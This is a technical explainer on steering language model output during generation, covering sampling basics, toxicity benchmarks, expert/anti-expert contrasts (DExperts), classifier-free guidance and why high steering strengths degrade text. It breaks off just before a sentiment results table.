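# Steering language models while they generate: expert contrasts, classifier-free guidance, and what fails at high strength

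## How a language model picks the next word, and how steering began

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots and autocomplete tools write by repeatedly making this prediction, picking a continuation and adding it to the text. People who build on these models often want the writing to have some property that the model does not reliably supply, such as a positive tone or freedom from insults. Researchers call this property the *attribute*. Developers can retrain the model on text that has the attribute, or they can steer the model, which means leaving it unchanged and adjusting its predictions while it writes.

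One family of steering methods compares two sets of predictions, say from a model tuned on friendly text and a model tuned on hostile text, and adds a multiple of the difference to the predictions of the model that does the writing (the *base model*). This multiple is called the *steering strength*. A strength of zero leaves the base model's predictions unchanged. As the strength rises, the intended attribute, such as friendliness, usually gets stronger, and at some point the text starts to become incoherent. Both effects depend on the short calculation that turns a model's scores into a word.

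### From scores to a word

Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries; "unfriendly" might enter as "un" and "friendly". For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the *logit*, which can be any number. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

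P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In an invented example, the text so far is "The soup was" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens. If "good" has a logit of 2, "cold" 1 and "awful" 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three changes nothing. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by e, or about 2.7, which is why modest additions can have large effects.

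*Sampling* draws one token at random according to these probabilities, so "good" is drawn about two times in three. *Temperature* divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and favours the most likely token, while one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The *nucleus* is the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities sum to at least a chosen share. With a share of 0.9, "good" and "cold" together reach 91%, so "awful" drops out and its probability is divided between the other two.

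| Next token | Logit | Softmax | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Nucleus of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| cold | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| awful | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0 |

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which investigated why a good model could write badly. They gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. A search for the most probable continuation got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university, while sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They blamed the gibberish on an "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up often enough to derail a passage. A fixed cut-off, such as keeping the top 40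 tokens, works poorly because the number of sensible continuations ranges from one to hundreds depending on the context. The nucleus changes size with the context instead. The tail also matters in steering, because adding to the logits can lift a token out of it.

### Measuring what comes out

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a reference language model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token. If the model assigned every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8, as if each token were picked at random from eight equally likely options. Researchers usually read lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent text, but Holtzman and colleagues found that very low values go with repetitive loops and argued for aiming at the perplexity of human text.

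Perplexity doesn't reliably catch repetition, so it needs to be paired with a measure that does, usually the *distinct n-gram ratio*. This is the number of different words, or different two-word phrases, divided by the total number of words generated. "The cat and the dog" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) used the ratio on chat systems that answered nearly everything with "I don't know". Papers on steering report it as Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3, for one-, two- and three-token phrases.

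*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log(P(i)/Q(i))

This measure is zero when the two distributions agree. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 in the soup example moves the distribution by about 0.12, using natural logarithms. Unlike the other two measures, it doesn't require finished text, so a method can track it at each token and use it to limit the steering.

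### Toxicity as the usual test

Much of the early work on steering tried to stop models from producing abuse, and *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) became the common benchmark. The dataset contains 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of a toxicity scale. Each sentence is cut in half, and the first half, which averages 11.7 tokens, is the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic themselves. The harmless prompts are a better test because any abuse that follows them comes from the model.

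For each prompt, the tester generates and scores 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, typically with a nucleus of 0.9. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. On harmless prompts, the smallest GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48; on toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. Both measures describe the worst case, so they look harsher than a typical output would. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a chance below 3% would give a toxicity probability of 0.48.

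The scores come from Perspective, a free classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues compared it with their own judgements on two samples of 100 texts. Agreement was 88% on web documents, with a correlation of 0.83, and 80% on GPT-2's output, with a correlation of 0.65. The classifier is therefore weaker on generated text, which is what steering papers use it to score. It also overrates toxicity in African American English and in sentences that merely mention a minority identity, partly because it relies on individual words.

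Researchers disagree about what a given score means. Gehman and colleagues treated it as a probability, reasoning that Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, calls the score uncalibrated because Jigsaw normalises it against a set that is half toxic. Much less than half of real text is toxic, so the second reading seems safer. Under that reading, if one text scores 0.7 and another 0.4, we can conclude little more than that the first ranks as more toxic.

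Even the ranking of methods has changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without always announcing it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the prompts in February 2023, and the number of toxic ones fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper also rescored the published outputs of several detoxification methods. The expected maximum toxicity of one of them, UDDIA, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the text was unchanged. Most of the methods kept their relative order, but UDDIA and one other did not. Toxicity levels from papers of different years are therefore not comparable, though a curve from a single paper, scored at a single time, can still show how a method responds to changes in steering strength. Rescoring everything will soon be impossible, as Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition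 Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

### From classifiers to a difference

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, describe the task of controlled generation as producing a continuation that flows naturally from the prompt and has the desired attribute. Fine-tuning the model on suitable text is the obvious way to do it, but the model then picks up everything else about that text too. Generating many continuations and throwing away the unsuitable ones works in principle and wastes most of the effort when the attribute is rare. The early steering methods started instead from Bayes' rule:

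P(text | attribute) ∝ P(text) × P(attribute | text)

The base model already supplies the first factor, and a classifier can supply the second. The methods differ in how they use the classifier's output to choose the next token.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) steers a model by changing its hidden states, the internal numbers that represent the text so far. At each token, a small classifier reads these states and estimates how likely the text is to have the desired attribute. A backward pass then computes the gradient, the direction in which to shift the states to raise that estimate. The model recomputes its prediction from the shifted states and samples the next token from it. The steering strength depends on the size of each shift and the number of shifts per token, usually 3 to 10. A strength of zero leaves the original model unchanged.

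Without a limit, the shifts soon produce nonsense that the classifier still scores highly, so PPLM also penalises KL divergence from the unsteered model and blends the two sets of predictions. Steering still reduced fluency, by an amount that depended on the attribute. Human raters found 46.9% of topic-steered samples on topic, against 11.1% without steering, while fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Steering for sentiment gained less accuracy and lost more fluency, with accuracy rising from 19.3% to 39.6% and fluency falling from 3.54 to 2.79. PPLM was also slow, taking about 3.1 seconds per token on the largest GPT-2, compared with 0.06 for the plain model.

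*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) adjusts the output probabilities instead of the hidden states. A classifier trained on finished texts has little evidence to use halfway through a sentence, so Yang and Klein cut each training text at every possible point and gave every fragment the label of the whole text. The classifier thus learned to predict whether the finished text would have the attribute. During generation, it scores the base model's 200 most likely next tokens, and FUDGE multiplies each token's probability by its score. When completing couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, FUDGE produced the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for PPLM. Multiplying the classifier's logits by a constant would control the steering strength, but Yang and Klein chose not to do this because it departs from Bayes' rule.

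*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), which appeared some months before FUDGE, uses a small language model as its classifier. It trains this model on texts that each begin with a class label, such as positive or negative. At every generation step, it runs the model twice on the text so far, once under each label. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and Bayes' rule combines the two sets into the probability that each possible next token belongs to the wanted class. An ordinary classifier would have to read every candidate token separately. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token on the same large GPT-2. An exponent greater than 1 on the class probability sets the steering strength, and a filter that removes low-rated tokens strengthens it further.

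Comparing two labels also reduces the bias towards the subject of the training data. A model trained on film reviews tends to turn any prompt towards films, and under the positive label alone it will give words like "cinematic" a higher probability. It does the same under the negative label, so comparing the two largely cancels the bias towards films and leaves the difference in sentiment.

A method that already has two opposed sets of predictions hardly needs a classifier. Liu and colleagues skipped the class probabilities and added a multiple of the difference between the two predictors' logits to the base model's logits. They reported stronger steering than GeDi's, but they ran GeDi with its released models and recommended settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this change. A plausible reason for a gain is that the difference in logits has no upper limit, while a class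 probability cannot exceed 1, which leaves GeDi little room to separate tokens that all score close to 1.

The absence of a ceiling is also a hazard, as an older experiment had already shown. To stop their chat systems from answering "I don't know" so often, Li and colleagues scored each reply by its log-probability given the user's message, minus a multiple of its log-probability with no message at all. The subtraction penalised fluent phrases as well as stock ones, and the system began to pick ungrammatical replies. A multiple below 1 should in theory have prevented this, but it did not, so they applied the penalty only to the first few words of a reply, because the errors tended to appear late.

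*Activation steering* intervenes earlier, adding a scaled vector to the hidden states at some layer of the network. For example, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) added the difference between a model's activations for "Love" and for "Hate". Adding a difference to the logits shifts the odds between any two tokens by an amount that can be computed beforehand. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of an internal vector, by contrast, depends on the hidden state it is added to and on what the later layers do with it.

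## How a scaled difference changes the next-word probabilities

Steering by comparison needs one set of predictions that favours the attribute and one that disfavours it. The *contrast* of a token, d, is its log-probability under the favoured predictor minus its log-probability under the disfavoured one. It is zero where the two agree. At each step the method multiplies every token's starting probability by exp(α·d), where α is the steering strength, and then divides by the total so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

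P_α(i) = P(i) · exp(α·dᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ P(j) · exp(α·dⱼ)

The total, Z, is the *normaliser*. Since exp(d) equals the ratio of the two predictors' probabilities, a token that is twice as likely under the favoured predictor gains a factor of 2 at strength 1, 4 at strength 2 and 8 at strength 3.

The operation is older than language models. Probability theorists call it *exponential tilting* and use it to study rare events because it makes rare outcomes likely, as *A unified perspective on exponential tilt and bridge algorithms for rare trajectories* (2023) explains. In text generation, the same property causes problems at high strength.

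### One rule with different starting points

In DExperts, the favoured predictor is an *expert*, a model tuned on text with the wanted attribute, and the disfavoured one is an *anti-expert*, tuned on text with the unwanted attribute. Liu and colleagues write the rule as z + α(z⁺ − z⁻), where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, expert and anti-expert. Log-probabilities would give the same result, because each model's logits and log-probabilities differ by the same amount for every token.

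Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the expert with the base model. Substituting z for z⁺ turns the rule into (1 + α)z − αz⁻.

Classifier-free guidance has the same form, with a prompt making the difference instead of a second model. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, run one language model twice at each step, once with the user's prompt and once without it. They reach their formula through Bayes' rule, and it starts from the unprompted predictions:

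log P(no prompt) + γ · [log P(prompt) − log P(no prompt)]

The multiplier γ is the *guidance scale*. At γ = 0 the model ignores the prompt, and at γ = 1 it follows the prompt as usual. Only the amount above 1 is steering, so γ = 1 + α, and γ = 1.5 gives a steering strength of α = 0.5. Predictions made with a *negative prompt*, which describes what to move away from, can replace the unprompted predictions in the same formula.

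| Method | Starting point | Favoured predictor | Disfavoured predictor | Combined logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | base model | expert | anti-expert | z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) |
| DExperts without an expert | base model | base model | anti-expert | (1 + α)z − αz⁻ |
| Guidance | model with prompt | model with prompt | model without prompt | (1 + α)z_prompt − αz_none |

In both of the last two rows, a strength of −1 reproduces the disfavoured predictor exactly, and positive strengths continue along the same line past the starting point, away from that predictor. Full DExperts differs because its base model is separate from the expert and the anti-expert, so in general no strength reproduces either of them.

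Papers on image generation often use a scale on which 0, rather than 1, gives ordinary generation. *Progress by Pieces* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) uses s for this multiplier, and *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses λ; both are equivalent to α here. A "guidance scale" of 3 in either paper therefore corresponds to γ = 4 in the notation of Sanchez and colleagues.

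Even after conversion, equal strengths can produce different amounts of steering. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, apply the rule to the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning, and point out that one unit of α is the distance between those two models. If further fine-tuning doubled every contrast, a strength of 1 would do what a strength of 2 did before. They compare contrasts by KL divergence from the base model rather than by α.

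### A worked example

Suppose a base model is continuing a film review that begins "The film was", and only four tokens are possible. (Real tokenisers would split "Oscar-winning" into pieces.) The second column gives the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, and the other columns give the steered probabilities.

| Next token | Ratio | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
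| good | 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| slow | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| bad | 0.25 | 0.199 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0003 | 0.000005 |
| Oscar-winning | 20 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

At α = 2, for instance, the unnormalized weights are 0.50 × 2² = 2 for "good", 0.30 × 0.5² = 0.075 for "slow", 0.199 × 0.25² = 0.012 for "bad" and 0.001 × 20² = 0.4 for "Oscar-winning". Dividing each by their sum, 2.49, gives the α = 2 column in the table.

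Up to a strength of about 1.5, the steering does what a user would hope. The two unfavourable words lose probability and "good" gains nearly all of it, peaking at 0.87. Beyond that strength, "good" loses probability to "Oscar-winning", which the base model would have used once in a thousand times. "Good" is still twice as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert, but the ratio for "Oscar-winning" is ten times as large, so each further unit of strength multiplies the probability of "Oscar-winning" relative to "good" by another ten.

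The expert itself may rarely use "Oscar-winning". The ratios in the table would hold, for example, if the expert gave "good" a probability of 0.80 and "Oscar-winning" 0.02, while the anti-expert gave them 0.40 and 0.001. At α = 4 the steered model would then write "Oscar-winning" 95% of the time, although the base model, expert and anti-expert all give it a probability of 2% or less. Strong steering favours words with a high ratio of expert to anti-expert probability, even if the expert rarely uses them, so a higher α does not necessarily make the text more like the expert's.

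### What rises, and what can fall again

The *log-odds* of two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, follow the simplest pattern. The normaliser is the same for both tokens, so it cancels:

log[P_α(i)/P_α(j)] = log[P(i)/P(j)] + α(dᵢ − dⱼ)

This is a straight line in α, as Reichherzer and colleagues note. In the example, "good" starts with odds of 500 to 1 over "Oscar-winning". Each unit of strength divides these odds by 10, so they go from 500 to 50, 5 and 0.5, and the two words become equally likely at a strength of about 2.7. The first two columns of probabilities would not worry a user who looked only at them, because "Oscar-winning" rises only from 0.1% to 2%, but the odds are already falling by the same factor of 10 as in later steps.

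The probability of a single token does not follow a straight line, because it depends on all the others. Differentiating the logarithm of the rule with respect to α gives

slope of log P_α(i) = dᵢ − (mean of d under P_α)

A token gains probability as long as its contrast is above the current average and loses probability once the average has overtaken it. To find out how the average itself moves, weight each contrast by the change in its token's probability:

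slope of the mean contrast = Σᵢ P_α(i)(dᵢ − mean)dᵢ = Var(d)

The right-hand side is the variance of the contrast, which measures how widely the contrast is spread over the tokens that are currently possible. A variance is never negative, so the mean contrast rises as α increases, or stays flat if every possible token has the same contrast. A single token's probability may therefore fall throughout, rise throughout, or rise and then fall. It can't fall and then recover, because once the mean contrast exceeds the token's own contrast, it never drops back below. "Good" has a contrast of log 2, or 0.69, and the mean passes that value just before α = 1.5, so the probability of "good" starts to fall there.

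People who steer a model usually care about something other than the contrast, such as whether the sentence makes sense or whether a reader would find it friendly. Let f be a score for any such quality, with one value for each token. The same calculation gives

slope of the mean of f = Cov(f, d)

The covariance is positive when tokens with a high contrast also tend to score high on f, and negative when they tend to score low. It depends on which tokens are currently likely, so it can change sign as the strength rises. At low strength in the example, the comparison is mostly between "good" and the two words "slow" and "bad", and steering towards "good" improves the sentence. By α = 3, "slow" and "bad" have almost no probability. The choice is then between "good" and "Oscar-winning", which has the higher contrast but is the worse word for most films.

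The reversal can be measured with perplexity. If f is the log-probability that the base model gives each token, the average of f determines the base model's perplexity on the steered choice.

| α | Mean contrast | Variance of contrast | KL divergence from the base model | Perplexity under the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.13 | 0.76 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 5.5 |
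| 3 | 2.22 | 1.20 | 4.17 | 124 |
| 4 | 2.89 | 0.24 | 6.42 | 743 |

Perplexity improves slightly at first, because steering moves probability onto the word the base model already rated most likely. It then worsens rapidly as α increases. A test that stopped at α = 1 would suggest that steering caused no loss of fluency.

For this rule the KL divergence from the base model equals α times the mean contrast, minus log Z. Because the slope of log Z is the mean contrast, most of the terms cancel when we differentiate:

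slope of KL(P_α‖P) = α · Var(d)

At α = 0, the slope of the divergence is zero, while the slope of the mean contrast is Var(d). For small α, the gain in contrast therefore grows roughly in proportion to α and the divergence to α². Halving a small α halves the gain but removes about three quarters of the divergence, which is a good reason to expect weak steering to cause little divergence relative to the contrast it gains. The approximation fails once the variance changes, as it does here between α = 1 and α = 3, when a new token gains substantial probability.

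The rule also departs from the base model as little as possible, in KL divergence, for the mean contrast it reaches. If another distribution Q has the same mean contrast as P_α, its divergence from the base model is larger by exactly KL(Q‖P_α), which is never negative. When the text still breaks down, the likely cause is that the contrast gives high scores to unwanted tokens.

### Where the rule leads at very high strength

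As α grows without limit, the token with the largest contrast receives all the probability, however unlikely it was at the start. If several tokens tie for the largest contrast, they share the probability in proportion to their starting values. A token is excluded only if its starting probability is exactly zero, which is why Liu and colleagues restrict the choice to the base model's nucleus before they add the contrast. In the film example, a nucleus of 0.9 would have removed "Oscar-winning" and made "good" the most likely token. When a single token has the largest contrast, the KL divergence cannot exceed the negative logarithm of that token's starting probability. For "Oscar-winning" this limit is −log 0.001, or 6.9, and the divergence has nearly reached it at α = 4.

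A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so many tokens could have the largest ratio, and most of them are rare. The ratio of two tiny probabilities is also hard to learn accurately, because the token seldom appeared in that context in either model's training data. Some of the tokens that become most likely at high strength may therefore owe their large ratios to model errors and have little to do with the attribute.

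Zhou and colleagues tested the limit directly in models that generate an image as a sequence of tokens, as a language model generates text. They used three models with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and always took the top-scoring token. Choosing by the prompted logits alone (α = 0) produced images of almost a single colour. Choosing by the contrast alone, which corresponds to infinite strength, produced excessively complicated textures, and ordinary guidance fell in between. Averaged over 500 images, three measures of visual complexity were mostly highest for the contrast-only images and lowest for the prompted-only images. The contrast added detail that the prompted logits lacked, and the prompted logits kept that detail within bounds. Odd details damage an image less than they do a sentence, so we can't infer from this result the strength at which text would fail.

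Raising α scales only the contrast, while lowering the temperature after steering also scales the base model's starting scores. Dividing the combined logits by a temperature of 0.5 doubles both, so the base model keeps its share of the influence. In the example at α = 2, this temperature change would raise the probability of "good" from 0.80 to 0.96, whereas raising α to 4 lowers it to 0.05.

### From single tokens to whole texts

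All of this concerns one token, with the preceding text held fixed. The aim that Sanchez and colleagues state is broader. They want to draw whole texts with probabilities proportional to

P(text | prompt)^γ / P(text)^(γ−1)

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so it seems that applying the token rule at every step should achieve this, and their derivation passes from one to the other by way of proportionality signs. But every step has its own normaliser, Zₜ, and multiplying the steps together gives

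stepwise probability of a text = [P(text | prompt)^γ / P(text)^(γ−1)] / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

A proportionality can omit a factor only if that factor is the same for every text. The product of the normalisers varies between texts, because each Zₜ depends on the words written so far.

A two-token text shows the difference. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5, with or without the prompt. The second token is x or y, each with probability 0.5 without the prompt. The prompt changes these probabilities to 0.9 for x and 0.1 for y after A, but leaves them unchanged after B. The results below use γ = 2.

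| Text | With prompt | Without prompt | Weight | Whole-text steering | Stepwise steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A x | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| A y | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B x | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| B y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Whole-text steering begins with A 62% of the time, but stepwise steering does so only 50% of the time, because the prompt doesn't affect the first token's probabilities and the stepwise rule doesn't account for its effect on the second. The difference comes from the second token's normaliser, which is 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64 after A and 1 after B. For any γ above 1, the normaliser grows with the disagreement between the prompted and unprompted predictions, so stepwise guidance too rarely chooses openings after which the prompt would have more effect. These factors multiply across positions, so ten positions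 with a normaliser of 1.64 rather than 1 change the relative weight of two texts by a factor of about 140.

The same mistake is common with temperature. Lowering the temperature is another case of the rule, because it amounts to steering away from a predictor that gives every token the same probability. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a "common misconception" that sampling at a temperature of 0.5 is equivalent to squaring the probabilities of whole texts. In their example, "ab" has a probability of 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" has 0. (These add up to 0.90 instead of 1, but the error doesn't affect the comparison.) Squaring the probabilities of whole texts makes "a" the more likely first token, by 0.160 to 0.125. Squaring the first-token probabilities makes "b" more likely, by 0.250 to 0.160, because the probabilities of its two continuations are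 added before the squaring. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if the product of the normalisers is the same for every possible text.

This mistake still appears in work on guidance. Park and colleagues acknowledge that guidance doesn't generally sample from the reweighted distribution in diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. They then claim that it does so for whole sequences in models that work token by token, but the normalisers prevent this. *Cola2* (2026), which describes a text generator that uses both kinds of guidance, states that neither kind guarantees the intended distribution for the finished output.

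Sampling whole texts correctly is hard because the normaliser is a sum over every possible text. This sum has tens of thousands of terms for one token, and about 10⁹⁴ for a text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. According to *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025), an exact stepwise method would also have to weight each candidate token by the average value of everything that might follow it. In the example, this weight is 1.64 for A and 1 for B, but for real text it is usually infeasible to compute.

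*Sequential Monte Carlo* approximates the whole-text distribution by writing several candidate texts side by side. Each candidate's weight is the running product of its normalisers, and from time to time the method copies candidates with high weights and drops those with low ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses the method to write text that is likely under several prompts at once, and shows that with these weights the stepwise product of predictions recovers the whole-text distribution. The paper also gives an example of what happens without the weights. A model had to continue "The Fed says" using only words of five letters or fewer, and a filter blocked each token that would break the rule. The model wrote "the cost of a 30-yr fixed" and then "mortg", which the filter allowed but which had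 no good continuation.

It is less clear how much the correction matters in practice. Loula and colleagues tested it on code generation, database queries, goal inference and molecule design, and the methods whose output was closest to the whole-text distribution also performed best. But *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) applied a similar correction when combining predictions from several lines of reasoning, and found that it mostly changed the wording of the answers, not how well the model did the task. These findings are compatible, because a program that breaks a grammar rule is worthless, so one bad early token can ruin it, while an answer whose content is already settled can be worded in many ways. Steering for tone or topic is probably closer to the second case, at least at moderate strength. The correction can also be inaccurate. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when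 Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that current methods of this type do not accurately reproduce the sharpened whole-text distribution at realistic computing budgets.

Because of this gap, the token-level results also may not hold for a finished text. As α increases, the average total contrast of a text can only rise under whole-text steering, by the same variance argument as before, but it can fall under stepwise steering. Suppose that the first token is again A or B, now with contrasts of 0.5 and −0.5. After B comes a choice between tokens with contrasts of 3 and −3, and after A the contrast is zero. Before steering, the options in each choice are equally likely. At a strength of 1, the model still picks B about a quarter of the time and then nearly always gains 3, so the total averages 1.03. At a strength of 4, it almost always picks A, and the total averages only 0.54. The stronger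 steering favors the higher-contrast token more at each choice, yet the text as a whole has less of what the steering was meant to add. Reichherzer and colleagues make a related point about the rate at which a model's outputs fail a test. Linear log-odds for tokens do not in general make the logarithm of that rate linear, so where they found a linear relationship, they treated it as an empirical result.

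## Steering with a pair of fine-tuned models: DExperts

DExperts runs three language models together: an unaltered base model, an expert and an anti-expert. They must share a vocabulary because the method combines their scores token by token. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) as the base model. They fine-tuned other copies of GPT-2, in three sizes from 124 to 774 million parameters, to serve as the expert and anti-expert.

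### One generation step

In an example from the paper, the text so far is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". All three models process this text and score the possible next tokens. The method keeps only the tokens in the base model's nucleus. For each one, it subtracts the anti-expert's logit from the expert's, multiplies the difference by α, and adds the result to the base model's logit. It then converts these sums to probabilities and samples the next token from them. All three models process the longer text to score the token after that.

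In this example the anti-expert gives "her" a higher score than "his", so steering makes "her" less likely. A list of banned words would let "her" through because the word is harmless, but here it can lead to a description of violence. In Liu and colleagues' slides, GPT-2 alone continued with "her hand" and described a struggle, while the steered model wrote that the man took the car keys and fled.

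Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the toxicity models on online comments that human annotators had labelled for a public competition. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators had marked it toxic, and as non-toxic if none had. This gave about 160,000 toxic comments for the anti-expert and 1.4 million non-toxic ones for the expert. They fine-tuned the sentiment models on only 4,963 positive and 4,650 negative film reviews, averaging about 23 tokens each. Fine-tuning each of the largest sentiment models took about three minutes on one graphics processor, compared with more than 14 hours for the largest non-toxic expert.

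A non-toxic expert is useful even when the base model is already mostly inoffensive, because it shares the anti-expert's style. Both have learned to write like online commenters, so the subtraction removes much of that style and leaves the difference in toxicity, as with GeDi's two labels. The slides include an example of text generated without the subtraction. Given the opening "Trust in automation can only evolve from", the positive sentiment model alone wrote about the heart of a story and its fresh premise, and the negative one wrote about old Hollywood. When the base model and both sentiment models were combined, the text stayed on automation and business.

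### Less toxic text, at a modest cost in fluency

For the main test in 2021, Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and generated the benchmark's usual 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. They set α to 2.0 after examining the trade-off between toxicity and fluency, and measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Among other methods, they compared DExperts with *domain-adaptive pretraining*, which trains the base model further on the least toxic 2% of a web collection and involves no steering.

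| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Domain-adaptive pretraining | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small pair | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.83 |
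| DExperts, large pair | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

With the large pair, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.520 to 0.128. If the continuations were independent and equally risky, the chance for a single continuation would have fallen from about 2.9% to 0.55%. Perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4, about as much as with further pretraining, and the variety of phrases hardly changed. The small pair, whose models are about one-sixth the size, removed slightly more toxicity but raised perplexity further, so the method can reduce toxicity with less compute.

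Dropping the expert did more damage. With the base model in its place, the toxicity probability was 0.191, perplexity doubled to 52.0, and the share of distinct three-token phrases fell to 0.73. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast. The base model's output resembles general web text and the anti-expert's resembles hostile comments, so the difference between them includes style and subject as well as toxicity. They also kept α at 2.0 for this version, and since equal values of α can produce different amounts of steering, some of the damage may come from steering too hard. A lower strength might have given a better balance, but they did not report results for one.

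Human raters supported the main result. For 120 of the prompts, three raters compared each pair of continuations for toxicity, fluency and relevance to the prompt. They judged DExperts less toxic than each of the four alternatives more often than the reverse. Against plain GPT-2, the margin was 10 percentage points, with equal fluency. That is much smaller than the drop in toxicity probability might suggest, but most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless with or without steering, so raters will often see no difference in toxicity.

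Liu and colleagues also tested how much data the method needs by training the pair on samples of different sizes. Training on the smallest, which held 40,960 tokens or about 650 comments, took about three minutes and still reduced average maximum toxicity to roughly GeDi's level, though larger samples did better. Someone with an unusual idea of what counts as offensive could plausibly collect 650 examples by hand.

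The second test steered GPT-3 Ada, whose weights OpenAI kept private. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so the method could reweight only those. The toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same as for GPT-2, although the expert and anti-expert came from a different model. The published results for this test cover only toxicity, so the method's effect on fluency here is unknown.

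DExperts is slower than the base model alone because it runs three models. Generating a 20-token continuation took 0.094 seconds with GPT-2 Large alone, 0.186 with a small pair added and 0.334 with a large pair. GeDi took 0.276 seconds and PPLM more than 25.

### Steering sentiment in both directions

Sentiment allows a harder test, because the prompt itself can push the text towards the opposite sentiment. Liu and colleagues sorted prompts by generating 25 continuations of each with unsteered GPT-2 Large and having a classifier label them positive or negative. Prompts with 12 or 13 positive continuations counted as neutral, those with none as negative, and those with 24 or 25 as positive. They then steered towards positive text with α = 3.2 and towards negative text with α = −3.2, where the minus sign swaps the expert and the anti-expert. The versions without an expert used ±2.0.

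The table gives the percentage of continuations that the classifier labelled positive. Higher is better in the two columns for positive steering, and lower is better in the two for negative steering.

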